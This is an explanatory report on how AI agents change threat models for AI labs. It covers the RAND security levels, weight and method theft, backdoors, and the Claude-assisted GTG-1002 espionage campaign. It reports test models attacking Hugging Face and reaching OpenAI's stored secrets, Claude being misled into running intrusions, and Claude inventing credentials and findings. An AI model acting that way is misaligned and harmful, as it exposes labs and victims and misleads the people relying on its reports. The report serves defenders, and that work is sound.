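# AI-Enabled Cyberattacks on AI Labs: How Threat Models for Insider and External Intrusion Have Changed

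## What an AI lab has to protect, and from whom

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies hold things that criminals, commercial rivals and governments want. Until about 2025, their security plans assumed that only people would attack from outside or do harm from inside.

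AI agents have invalidated that assumption. An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can take many actions towards a goal with little or no human direction. Attackers can use agents to carry out much of a break-in, and labs give agents accounts on internal systems to write code and run experiments. Lab defenders now have to work out how their security plans should change when an attacker or insider can be an AI agent.

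In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing acted as both outside attackers and insiders. They attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, as Hiscott and Hendrycks recount in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). A month earlier, the cyber security chiefs of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had told business leaders that they had months, not years, to prepare, in the Five Eyes agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026).

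### What there is to steal or spoil

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner. In a 2024 report, RAND, an American research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company and sorted attackers into five classes and defences into five matching security levels. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the report's lead author compared the cost of making weights with the cost of using them. Estimates at the time put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief pays only the running cost. The lab also can't monitor the thief's requests, and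 a little further training removes the refusals that the lab trained in.

Nevo thought that how quickly stolen weights lose value depends on what the defender fears. If a country steals them to catch up economically, they lose value as better models appear within months, though the country might still gain years. A dangerous model remains useful to someone who wants to do harm, even after a more capable one exists.

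AI labs also have to protect their training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief one working model, a stolen method improves every model the thief goes on to train. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication would not have had a working model, but would have had an advantage in training each later generation. The thief would need enough chips, data and engineers to use the method, but without them could still sell it to someone who had them.

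Methods are also harder to secure than weights. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but the same training recipe may exist in source code, an internal document, chat messages and the memories of the people who devised it. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in casual conversation. Staff communications need protection partly because they can reveal these methods. An intruder can also use them to learn who has access to what and how colleagues write to one another, which makes it easier to deceive staff.

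Like any software company, an AI lab has to protect customer data, in this case the code, contracts and private questions that people type into a model. Losing this data harms the customers first and the lab's reputation soon after. A model's answers are also valuable to rivals, who can collect them to train their own models, a practice known as distillation.

Unreleased models may become the most important ones to protect. In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers defending labs against the strongest states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for a lab that has almost automated its own research. They expect that a frontier model will then provide more value through work inside the lab than through paying customers. Anyone who stole an unreleased model would get capabilities that nobody outside the lab had yet had a chance to prepare for. The essay *Closing the AI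 Security Gap* argues that companies protect their most advanced internal models less well than those models' capabilities warrant.

Security engineers group the possible harms to these assets by whether they breach confidentiality, availability or integrity. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and a thief who copies model weights breaches it. Availability means that systems keep running, and an attacker breaches it by flooding a data centre with traffic until it stops working. Integrity means that nobody has secretly changed a system. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives a backdoor as an example of a breach of integrity. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it meets a trigger chosen by the attacker.

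Banerjee and Aarne think that integrity gets the least attention of the three because an outage costs a lab revenue within the hour, while a secret change may cost it nothing until someone finds out. Routine performance tests will probably detect an attack that merely makes a model worse, so Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a model that still works well but serves somebody else. For example, a coding model might add subtle security flaws only when it detects that it is working on American government software. In the extreme case, which they call a secret loyalty, a model would pursue an attacker's interests everywhere, without a trigger. They thought this was beyond the models of the time.

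Simple backdoors are already practical. Banerjee and Aarne cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An outsider can put such documents on the public web, where they may enter a lab's training data if its filters miss them. The data for later stages of training is mostly private, so tampering with it usually requires inside access. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) includes an alleged case in which an intern sabotaged a model's training by altering code, though little about the case is public.

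### The stages of an intrusion

Defenders have standard names for the steps in breaking into a company. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, lists fourteen. Five are enough to follow the cases at AI labs, and at each of these, attackers used to run short of something that only people could supply.

The first is reconnaissance, in which the attacker learns what software the target runs, who works there and who its suppliers are. None of this is hard, but it takes attention, because somebody has to read every target's job adverts, staff profiles and public code.

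The attacker next gains first access, a foothold on one machine or account. This often involves a credential, a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may enter. The attacker may instead exploit a software flaw. The most prized kind is a zero-day, which is still unknown to those who could fix it when an attacker first exploits it. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that finding one can take an expert months. Even states have a limited stock and may not want to waste one on a lesser target. Many intrusions don't require a zero-day. The NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, warned that attackers who use AI to automate intrusions take advantage of unpatched systems, weak authentication and careless configuration.

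An intruder's first foothold seldom gives access to much, since an ordinary employee's account should not be able to read model weights. The intruder therefore tries to gain more privileges, for instance by finding an administrator's password in a forgotten file. This takes a working knowledge of many different systems and persistence through hours of failed attempts, and human intruders have to stop to rest.

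Lateral movement means going from the first compromised machine to others in the same organisation. Attackers doing this are short of coordination as well as people, and the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, gives some idea of how large the shortage is. The intruders, probably a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid a backdoor in SolarWinds' software updates. About 18,000 organisations installed it. The intruders planted further malicious software in just over 200 of them, or about 1%, and Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a person controlled every one of those attacks manually. The number was small partly by choice, since spies want particular targets and each extra one raises the risk of discovery, but running 200 intrusions manually is also a lot of work, even for a state.

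The last stage is exfiltration, moving data out of a system without permission. The attacker has to work out which of many thousands of files matter and then get them out without setting off an alarm. Weights fill very large files, so stealing them carefully may take many hours of work, while a training recipe may fit on a page.

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an argument on these shortages. They call a stage that gives attackers unusual trouble a bottleneck, and argue that the main danger of AI is that it could sharply reduce the resources needed to get through one. In more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, they found people asking models for help at every stage, from studying a target's staff to picking out sensitive documents in a large store. Their test gave the argument only modest support. The Gemini model they tried in early 2025 solved 11 of 50 hacking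 challenges, including one of the twelve hardest. They concluded that AI mostly made attackers faster and let them work on a larger scale.

That conclusion was soon out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites extensive research in which AI systems supported attackers at several steps of the attack chain. By April 2026, frontier models could cut the time needed to find flaws and build exploits from months to hours, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Record's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm about AI's threat to cybersecurity* quotes a warning that AI is shrinking the window between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. Labs therefore have less time to patch a flaw before attackers can use it.

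### Outsiders, insiders and the cases between

An external attacker starts with no authorised access to the lab's systems, while an insider has authorised access and causes harm, knowingly or not. An insider needs fewer steps to do damage because they already have initial access, may already hold the necessary privileges, and know where things are.

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the standard American definition of an insider threat. It covers anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, including former employees. It includes people who mean no harm, such as someone who mistypes an address and emails a sensitive document to a competitor, or someone who ignores a security update. Others act from greed or grievance, and some work with an outsider who recruited them.

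Even with trustworthy staff, this risk can remain high. Nevo asked listeners to imagine a lab chief who is 98% sure that each of 50 employees with access to the weights won't leak them. If each employee's decision is independent of the others', the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the lab is more likely than not to lose its weights. Nevo doubted that any chief executive knows 50 people that well.

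Several kinds of attacker fall between the definitions of insider and outsider. Contractors have real access but answer to another employer. Suppliers may never enter the building, yet SolarWinds' customers let intruders in by installing a routine update. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which likens the threats facing labs to those facing defence contractors, adds outsiders who become insiders by getting remote jobs through deception. An attacker using a stolen account may be the hardest to classify, because the logs attribute an outsider's activity to an employee.

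AI agents meet CISA's definition of an insider, except that the definition specifies a "person". Labs normally test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. But an agent needs access to real code and machines to do useful work, so the lab gives it credentials much as it would a new engineer. Official guidance does not yet reflect this. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, but the new material on AI deals with criminals who use it to deceive staff. Rex Booth, security chief at the software company SailPoint, argued in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that insiders now include AI agents operating inside a company.

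### What goes into a threat model

A threat model lists what a lab wants to protect, the attackers it wants to protect against, the routes they may use, and which attackers are out of scope. In the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, the assets are models above a capability threshold that the lab sets, the research and software that would help someone build comparable models, and the models' inputs and outputs. The adversary is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The routes include insiders, suppliers, physical break-ins, network attacks and inputs designed to compromise an AI system.

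The same document counts a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from its developers' intentions, as a distinct form of insider threat, but states that this version contains no measures specific to it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) has the opposite gap, concentrating on insiders and the models themselves and leaving out external hackers unless they collude with someone inside. Both exclusions are reasonable ways to keep a document to a manageable length, but a lab that treated either document as a complete plan would leave some threats unaddressed. It can identify those threats only because each document states what it excludes.

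Exclusions from a threat model also go out of date, usually because they rest on a guess about what an attack costs. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of likely attackers on model integrity because they judge the attack too technically difficult for the money. That was a fair judgement about human criminals. If AI agents make the difficult part cheap, the exclusion rests only on what criminals stand to gain, and someone has to check whether that is enough to justify it.

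Fenwick, an invented lab, has 200 staff and one unreleased model. An outside firm maintains Fenwick's code-testing system and holds a credential for it. One entry in Fenwick's threat model describes a criminal group that steals the firm's credential, enters the testing system, moves from there to the storage servers and copies the model's weights to sell them. The asset is the weights, the attacker is the criminal group, and the route runs through the outside firm. In 2024 Fenwick's security team marks this entry "unlikely" because the group has five competent members, who would need weeks in an unfamiliar network and could rob a dozen easier companies in the same time.

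Two years later the group has AI agents. The asset and the route are the same, but the reason for writing "unlikely" no longer holds. Fenwick has also given its own coding agent a credential for the testing system so that the agent can check its work. That agent could use the same route from the testing system to the storage servers as the thieves. The threat model has no entry for the agent because the form that Fenwick's team fills in starts with the attacker's identity and goal.

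## The 2024 RAND report: five classes of attacker, five levels of security

Like Fenwick's form, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) starts with the attacker. It sorts attackers by the people, time and money behind them, and sets out what a lab would need to stop each class from stealing its models. Later work has built on this scheme, including the draft SL5 standard, whose adversary matches the report's top class.

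The report's estimates describe what attackers could do in 2024, when GPT-4 was a frontier model. It treats AI mainly as a target for theft and seldom discusses how attackers might use it. It also covers only the theft of weights, not backdoors, outages or the theft of training methods.

### How the authors built the scheme

The authors interviewed 32 experts (31 according to their conclusion). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others included six national security officials, six people from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. The authors used these interviews and published accounts of past break-ins to list 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, such as guessing a password or bribing an engineer.

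The report lists an attack vector if the authors found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public. Outsiders can't check that testimony, but excluding it would have left out much of what states do, since many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

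The 38 vectors fall into nine groups. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen or guessed credentials, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a forgotten backup. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four are eavesdropping and other unusual routes into networks, physical access (from a USB stick left in a car park to a military takeover of the data centre), attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which means bribing, threatening or planting people. Strength in one group does not make up for weakness in another, so a lab with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen by a cleaner.

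### Classes and levels

The report labels the attacker classes OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity". Each class has an upper limit on people, time and money, and each security level, SL1 to SL5, should withstand the class with the same number.

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget | Answering level, with some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; better hackers attacking at random | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: access controls, login checks beyond a password, regular updates |
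| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| OC3 | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: few copies of the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
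| OC4 | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4: hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| OC5 | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: weights on a fully isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers |

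The classes also differ in the resources attackers start with. An OC3 group has substantial hacking infrastructure. An OC4 operation can also rely on a state for legal cover and intercepted communications. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

An independent layer is one that should hold even if every other layer has failed. The RAND report recommends more of these layers at the higher security levels because a well-resourced attacker can probably get through any single one.

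The higher levels come with weaker assurances. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the matching attackers, or most of them, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the highest-priority state operations. The authors thought SL5 was impossible in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the measures might take five years to develop. Their experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply on the top two levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

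### Two vectors, class by class

For each vector, the experts estimated the chance that a single operation by each class of attacker would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 defences. Success meant getting nearer to the weights, which might be only one step in a longer attack. The authors recorded the answers on a scale from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the authors call the results a "center of mass" of opinion. The results are informed guesses, and the estimates for criminals are firmer than those for states.

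The table gives the scores for four vectors as percentages.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Bribes and cooperation | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
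| Placing a trained candidate in a job | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

A single zero-day cost between $10,000 and $2.5 million on the market, depending on the software it affected. An OC1 amateur with $1,000 could not buy one and probably lacked the skill to find one. An OC2 professional might find one in several weeks, or spend the whole budget on the cheapest one. Ten OC3 professionals had months to search and up to $1 million to spend, and their estimated chance of success jumps to 60–80%. OC4 and OC5 operations could draw on flaws that their states had already found and stored, so each further use cost them little. An earlier RAND study had found that a typical zero-day stayed unknown to outsiders for five years after its discovery.

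These scores helped determine the security level at which each defence is introduced. As a rule, a measure against an attack vector first appears at the lowest level whose matching attacker class scores above 1 for that vector. For individual zero-days, that level is SL2, and higher levels add stronger measures. SL3 adds the second independent layer so that an attacker with an occasional zero-day still has another barrier to pass.

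Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, then 4 for OC3, so under the rule, defences against it start at SL3. The vector includes employees who already want to help an attacker out of anger or conviction, as well as those who take money. Recruiting them can be easier than it sounds, because recruiters don't have to reveal who they are or what they want. They can pose as campaigners for openness to an engineer who thinks the lab is too secretive, or offer payment for "trying out" a product. An OC4 intelligence agency scores no higher for bribery than an OC3 attacker. States have an advantage in slower methods, such as training someone for years to become an attractive job candidate.

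Nevo and colleagues place insiders in OC3 because a lab has to invest about as much to stop a well-placed insider as to stop a leading criminal group, even though an angry researcher acting alone has nothing like ten hackers and $1 million. The measures against the two overlap only partly, so SL3 includes both sets. Those aimed at insiders also help against an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. SL2 leaves insiders out entirely, although the report warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to a lab at that level.

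### What the authors told labs to do

The report gives a short list of urgent measures, most of which its authors thought labs could complete within about a year. The first is a security plan based on a comprehensive threat model. The report also recommends that labs keep fewer copies of the weights, store them in a few monitored places, and give fewer people access to them. For SL3, it suggests at most 100 people who can run their own code on the weights through a restricted connection, 50 who can work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 who can copy them. Some of the experts said that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

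Hardened interfaces make the number of people with access matter less. A researcher rarely needs to read the weights, only to run or adjust the model. A lab can therefore let researchers run any code on a secure server but cap the output, for instance at one gigabyte per person per month. At that rate, a lone thief would need 1,000 months, or more than 80 years, to copy a one-terabyte model. But if the lab gives 50 people a quota, as the authors suggest, an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could finish in 20 months. The authors also advise labs to assume that a thief might need only a tenth of the data or less, because compressed or partial copies may still work well. Copying a tenth would take two months. Because individual quotas are not enough, the authors also suggest capping total output, for example at 1% of the weights' size per year.

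An insider-threat programme consists of background checks for all staff, screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems, and an easy way to report concerns. The report cites an American defence study of employees convicted of taking material out, which found that in almost 40% of cases somebody had noticed troubling behaviour before the arrest.

The report also recommends that labs hire independent red teams, groups of skilled attackers who test a client's defences. At SL3, this should be an elite outside team with substantial funding, the system's design and code, and a set of employee credentials, so that it can simulate attacks by insiders as well as outsiders.

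The last measure, confidential computing, protects weights while the model is running. A lab can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a computer must decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a protected part of the hardware. The decryption key never leaves that part, only code the lab has audited can run there, and only the model's answers come out. The experts overwhelmingly supported this measure, although in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for full use and the versions for AI chips did not yet protect against physical attack.

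### What if expert work becomes cheap?

People, time and money rise together in the table of attacker classes. That was reasonable in 2024, when an attacker who wanted the work of 100 experts had to recruit that many. The report acknowledged that AI might change this. It said that spearphishing, the writing of deceptive messages tailored to one person, would probably be among the first attacks to benefit, because language models were already automating it. It marked seven of the 38 vectors as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering (tricking staff), password guessing and all five of the AI-specific vectors. It also warned that its scores held only for the present and might underestimate the threat.

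Neither finding zero-days nor gaining further privileges after a break-in got a mark. By 2026 AI had greatly sped up finding zero-days, as the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned.

In 2026, RAND extended the scheme from weights to training methods in a report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, including Nevo. The report lists 44 attack vectors and defines five "insight security levels", again matched to five attacker classes. These supplement the 2024 levels, so a lab could aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its methods. The study's participants rated human intelligence and careless staff as highly feasible routes for every class, including amateurs. In 2024, bribery had scored 1 for the two lowest classes. The ratings may differ because a method is easier to give away than a terabyte of weights.

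Under the 2024 definitions, the price of expert work would have to fall to roughly a tenth of its current level before an OC3 group could buy as much of it as an OC4 operation. An OC4 operation employs 100 people for a year, or about 25,000 working days, on up to $10 million, which is up to $400 a day. An OC3 group with $1 million could pay for the same number of days if each cost $40. AI would therefore have to supply a day of competent work at that price, and it could do so only for tasks done at a keyboard, while some of the 100 people in OC4 are spies and burglars.

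Attack vectors that depend on patience would change first. One of the 38 is the neglected entry point, such as the password recovery procedure, which scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 2 for OC3. According to the report, finding such an entry point takes a slow, systematic and meticulous search, but using it should then be fairly easy. An AI agent that can search competently all night removes most of that difficulty.

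A wider supply of zero-days would do more damage to the scheme. *Securing AI Model Weights* assumes that only states have large numbers of them. China, for example, requires researchers to report flaws to the government before telling the company responsible. The report argues that an attacker with 50 zero-days can defeat monitoring software and modest layered defences that would stop an attacker with two. If a criminal group can use AI to find flaws in bulk, it can build up a large supply without being a state. A lab at SL3 would then have two independent layers of defence against an OC3 group, although the report calls for four against attackers with many zero-days.

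Cheap labour also lets attackers afford more failed attempts. The RAND report scores the chance that a single operation succeeds, and notes that the combined chance rises with the number of attempts. Suppose an amateur has a 10% chance of getting a step closer to the weights, which falls within the lowest score, 1. If 20 amateurs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since one software update can stop everybody who relies on the same flaw. Even so, a lab can't treat a score of 1 as safe once many more people are able to try.

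The insider threat changes too. OC3 includes both employees, who have access but may have little hacking skill, and criminal groups, who have the skill but no access. An employee who can rent the skill has both, but the scores don't reflect this combination because they rate each attack vector separately, based on whichever member of the class is best at it.

Other parts of the scheme should hold up better. Nine vectors in the score table are out of reach for OC1 to OC3 and open only to states (the report's text gives the number as eight in one place and about a dozen in another). Most of them depend on soldiers, agents inside the building, influence over a technical standard, or a financial hold on the company, rather than on analysis. AI may help plan such operations, but people still have to carry them out.

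A small group with good AI agents could therefore belong to OC4 for software flaws and to OC3 or lower for break-ins and bribery. The 2024 scheme has no class for such a group, because it ranks all attackers on a single scale where each class can do everything the classes below it can. The report acknowledges that this is a simplification and tells readers to adjust it for attackers who do not fit. It also defines each class by what an operation can do, and states that this definition overrides the class's title. A syndicate that can do the work of 100 experts is thus no longer in OC3, even though that class is titled "cybercrime syndicates."

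Under this scheme, Fenwick's security team would have put the five thieves in OC3 in 2024, since they were too many for OC2, and aimed for SL3. Now it would have to check, for each of the 38 vectors, whether the thieves had lacked expert work or something else. Where they had lacked expert work, as with the route from the testing system to the storage servers, the team has reason to adopt SL4 measures such as extra independent layers and hardware limits on outgoing data. It could leave the guards on the door at SL3.

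## The 2025 espionage campaign carried out with Claude

In defining its attacker classes, RAND assumed that attackers had to recruit more experts to get more expert work done. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that was getting much of this work from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The company called the group GTG-1002 (GTG is short for "generative threat group", its label for people who abuse AI). It described the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

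Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group carried out the campaign. The group attacked roughly thirty organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and alerted the authorities and affected organisations. It did not name the targets, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the technology companies was an AI lab.

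### What Claude did and what people decided

The operators built an attack framework that split each intrusion into small tasks, assigned them to several copies of Claude, and tracked the results. They misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used standard software for penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to break into its systems to find weaknesses.

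| Phase | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Scanned several targets at once, listed hundreds of services and picked out valuable systems such as databases | Whether to move from looking to attacking |
| First access | Found flaws, wrote and tested code to exploit them, and reported the results | Whether to use the exploit |
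| Credentials and lateral movement | Collected passwords and keys, tested which systems each one opened, and mapped the internal network | Whether to use the credentials, and on which sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | What to take out and keep |
| Keeping records | Documented every phase so that work could resume after a break | Which follow-on operations to run |

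Anthropic gives timings for two examples. In one, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, build an exploit and gain a foothold, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude worked through a database for two to six hours, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on it. Humans therefore accounted for about 3% to 5% of the working time in these examples.

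*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic study, adds that Claude changed its approach when it encountered systems the operators had not anticipated. Claude also compressed tens of thousands of internal records and design documents for removal, although a person directed the final download. AI labs record their training methods in documents of this kind.

### How Anthropic arrived at 80 to 90%

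Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. At the operation's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than a person could type. Far more data also went into the model than text came out, which suggested that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a human reader. Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

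The figure is only a rough guide, since Anthropic did not publish the calculation. Its full report applies the percentage to "tactical" work, while its shorter summary applies it to the whole campaign. The speed of the requests is good evidence that software issued the commands, but it isn't a measure of how difficult each one was. The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part and said it took a lot of human work.

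Klein thought that without AI the campaign would have taken a team of about ten, the number RAND assigns to an OC3 operation. If he is right, a few operators with a good framework could do as much work as a leading criminal group.

Anthropic corrected its summary a day after publication because it had wrongly given the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary published the following week, *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, still referred to thousands of actions per second.

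Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is probably smaller for passwords, which software can test by trying them, than for documents, because judging whether a document is secret takes knowledge of the subject.

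### The critics' case

Many security researchers complained that they couldn't check or use the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that defenders can search for in their own systems. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to intervene.

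The attribution to China drew objections too. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reports the complaint that Anthropic asserted the link without technical evidence, and counts the AI scientist Yann LeCun among the doubters. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He said the group also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not disclose everything, so outsiders have to take part of the attribution on trust.

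Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, because it sells AI and its report advises security teams to use AI for defence. But the report also describes the company's product helping spies and making things up, which reflects badly on Anthropic.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner could watch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Later cases make this explanation less necessary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes another group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them university students, who used Claude for a long espionage operation against about fifty organisations. Attackers may accept some risk of detection in return for a better model.

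The critics were right about the tools, and Anthropic had made the same point in its original report. In September 2026, it repeated that none of the cyber operations it had found depended on an entirely new technique. But AI had made familiar attacks much easier to attempt. This time Anthropic also published indicators of compromise for several groups.

The FBI, Microsoft and Amazon have since described attacks in which AI agents carried out many of the steps, so the general claim no longer depends on Anthropic's word, although the figure of 80 to 90% for GTG-1002 still does.

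### The study of 832 banned accounts

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published a study of 832 of the accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all fourteen ATT&CK categories.

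They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which measures how worrying a case is rather than how likely an attack is to succeed. Up to 35 points were for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm, including the interface used, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues explain that they added these parts instead of multiplying them so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would not score zero.

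The study's main findings were that attackers were using AI for more dangerous work, that the usual signs of a dangerous attacker had become unreliable, and that MITRE's catalogue lacked entries for the behaviour that now mattered most.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Most attackers still used Claude to prepare, and 560 of the 832 used it to write malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Between the two halves of the year, use of AI to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing messages fell by 8.6%. Better detection may explain some of the rise in risk, and the sample contains only people Anthropic caught.

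Analysts used to treat a wide range of techniques as a sign of a skilled, well-funded attacker because someone had to learn each one, but a model can now supply them. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, which means the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores.

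GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The paper attributes the difference to the group's scaffolding, the code and tools around the model. One attacker might ask Claude for a script, run it, and come back an hour later with an error message. Another might use the same 30 techniques through a framework that passes each result straight back to the model, which chooses the next step while also attacking several other targets in parallel. A list of techniques would not distinguish the two attackers, and ATT&CK had no entry for an agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next.

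This account of GTG-1002 is convincing, but it relies heavily on that one case. Anthropic's staff and software also assigned the scores, so the study is not an independent test of whether better scaffolding leads to more harm. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of files that attackers left behind, found that an attacker's existing skill still had a large effect. Novices could create malicious tools but had limited success, while experts built "astonishing" ones. Both studies could be right if building a good framework takes skill but using someone else's takes much less.

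### Frameworks that can switch between models

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen GTG-1002's methods in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some attackers had built their own frameworks, while others had downloaded public ones such as PentAGI, which reproduce much of the same scaffolding.

Artex, another public framework, appeared in August 2026. Its user describes a goal in ordinary words, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that it works with any language model, including Claude, OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The FBI warned that some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that people with minimal technical expertise could use Artex to attack many targets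 at once. The copies that attackers controlled most often used DeepSeek's models, because these were capable and fairly cheap and had few noticeable safeguards.

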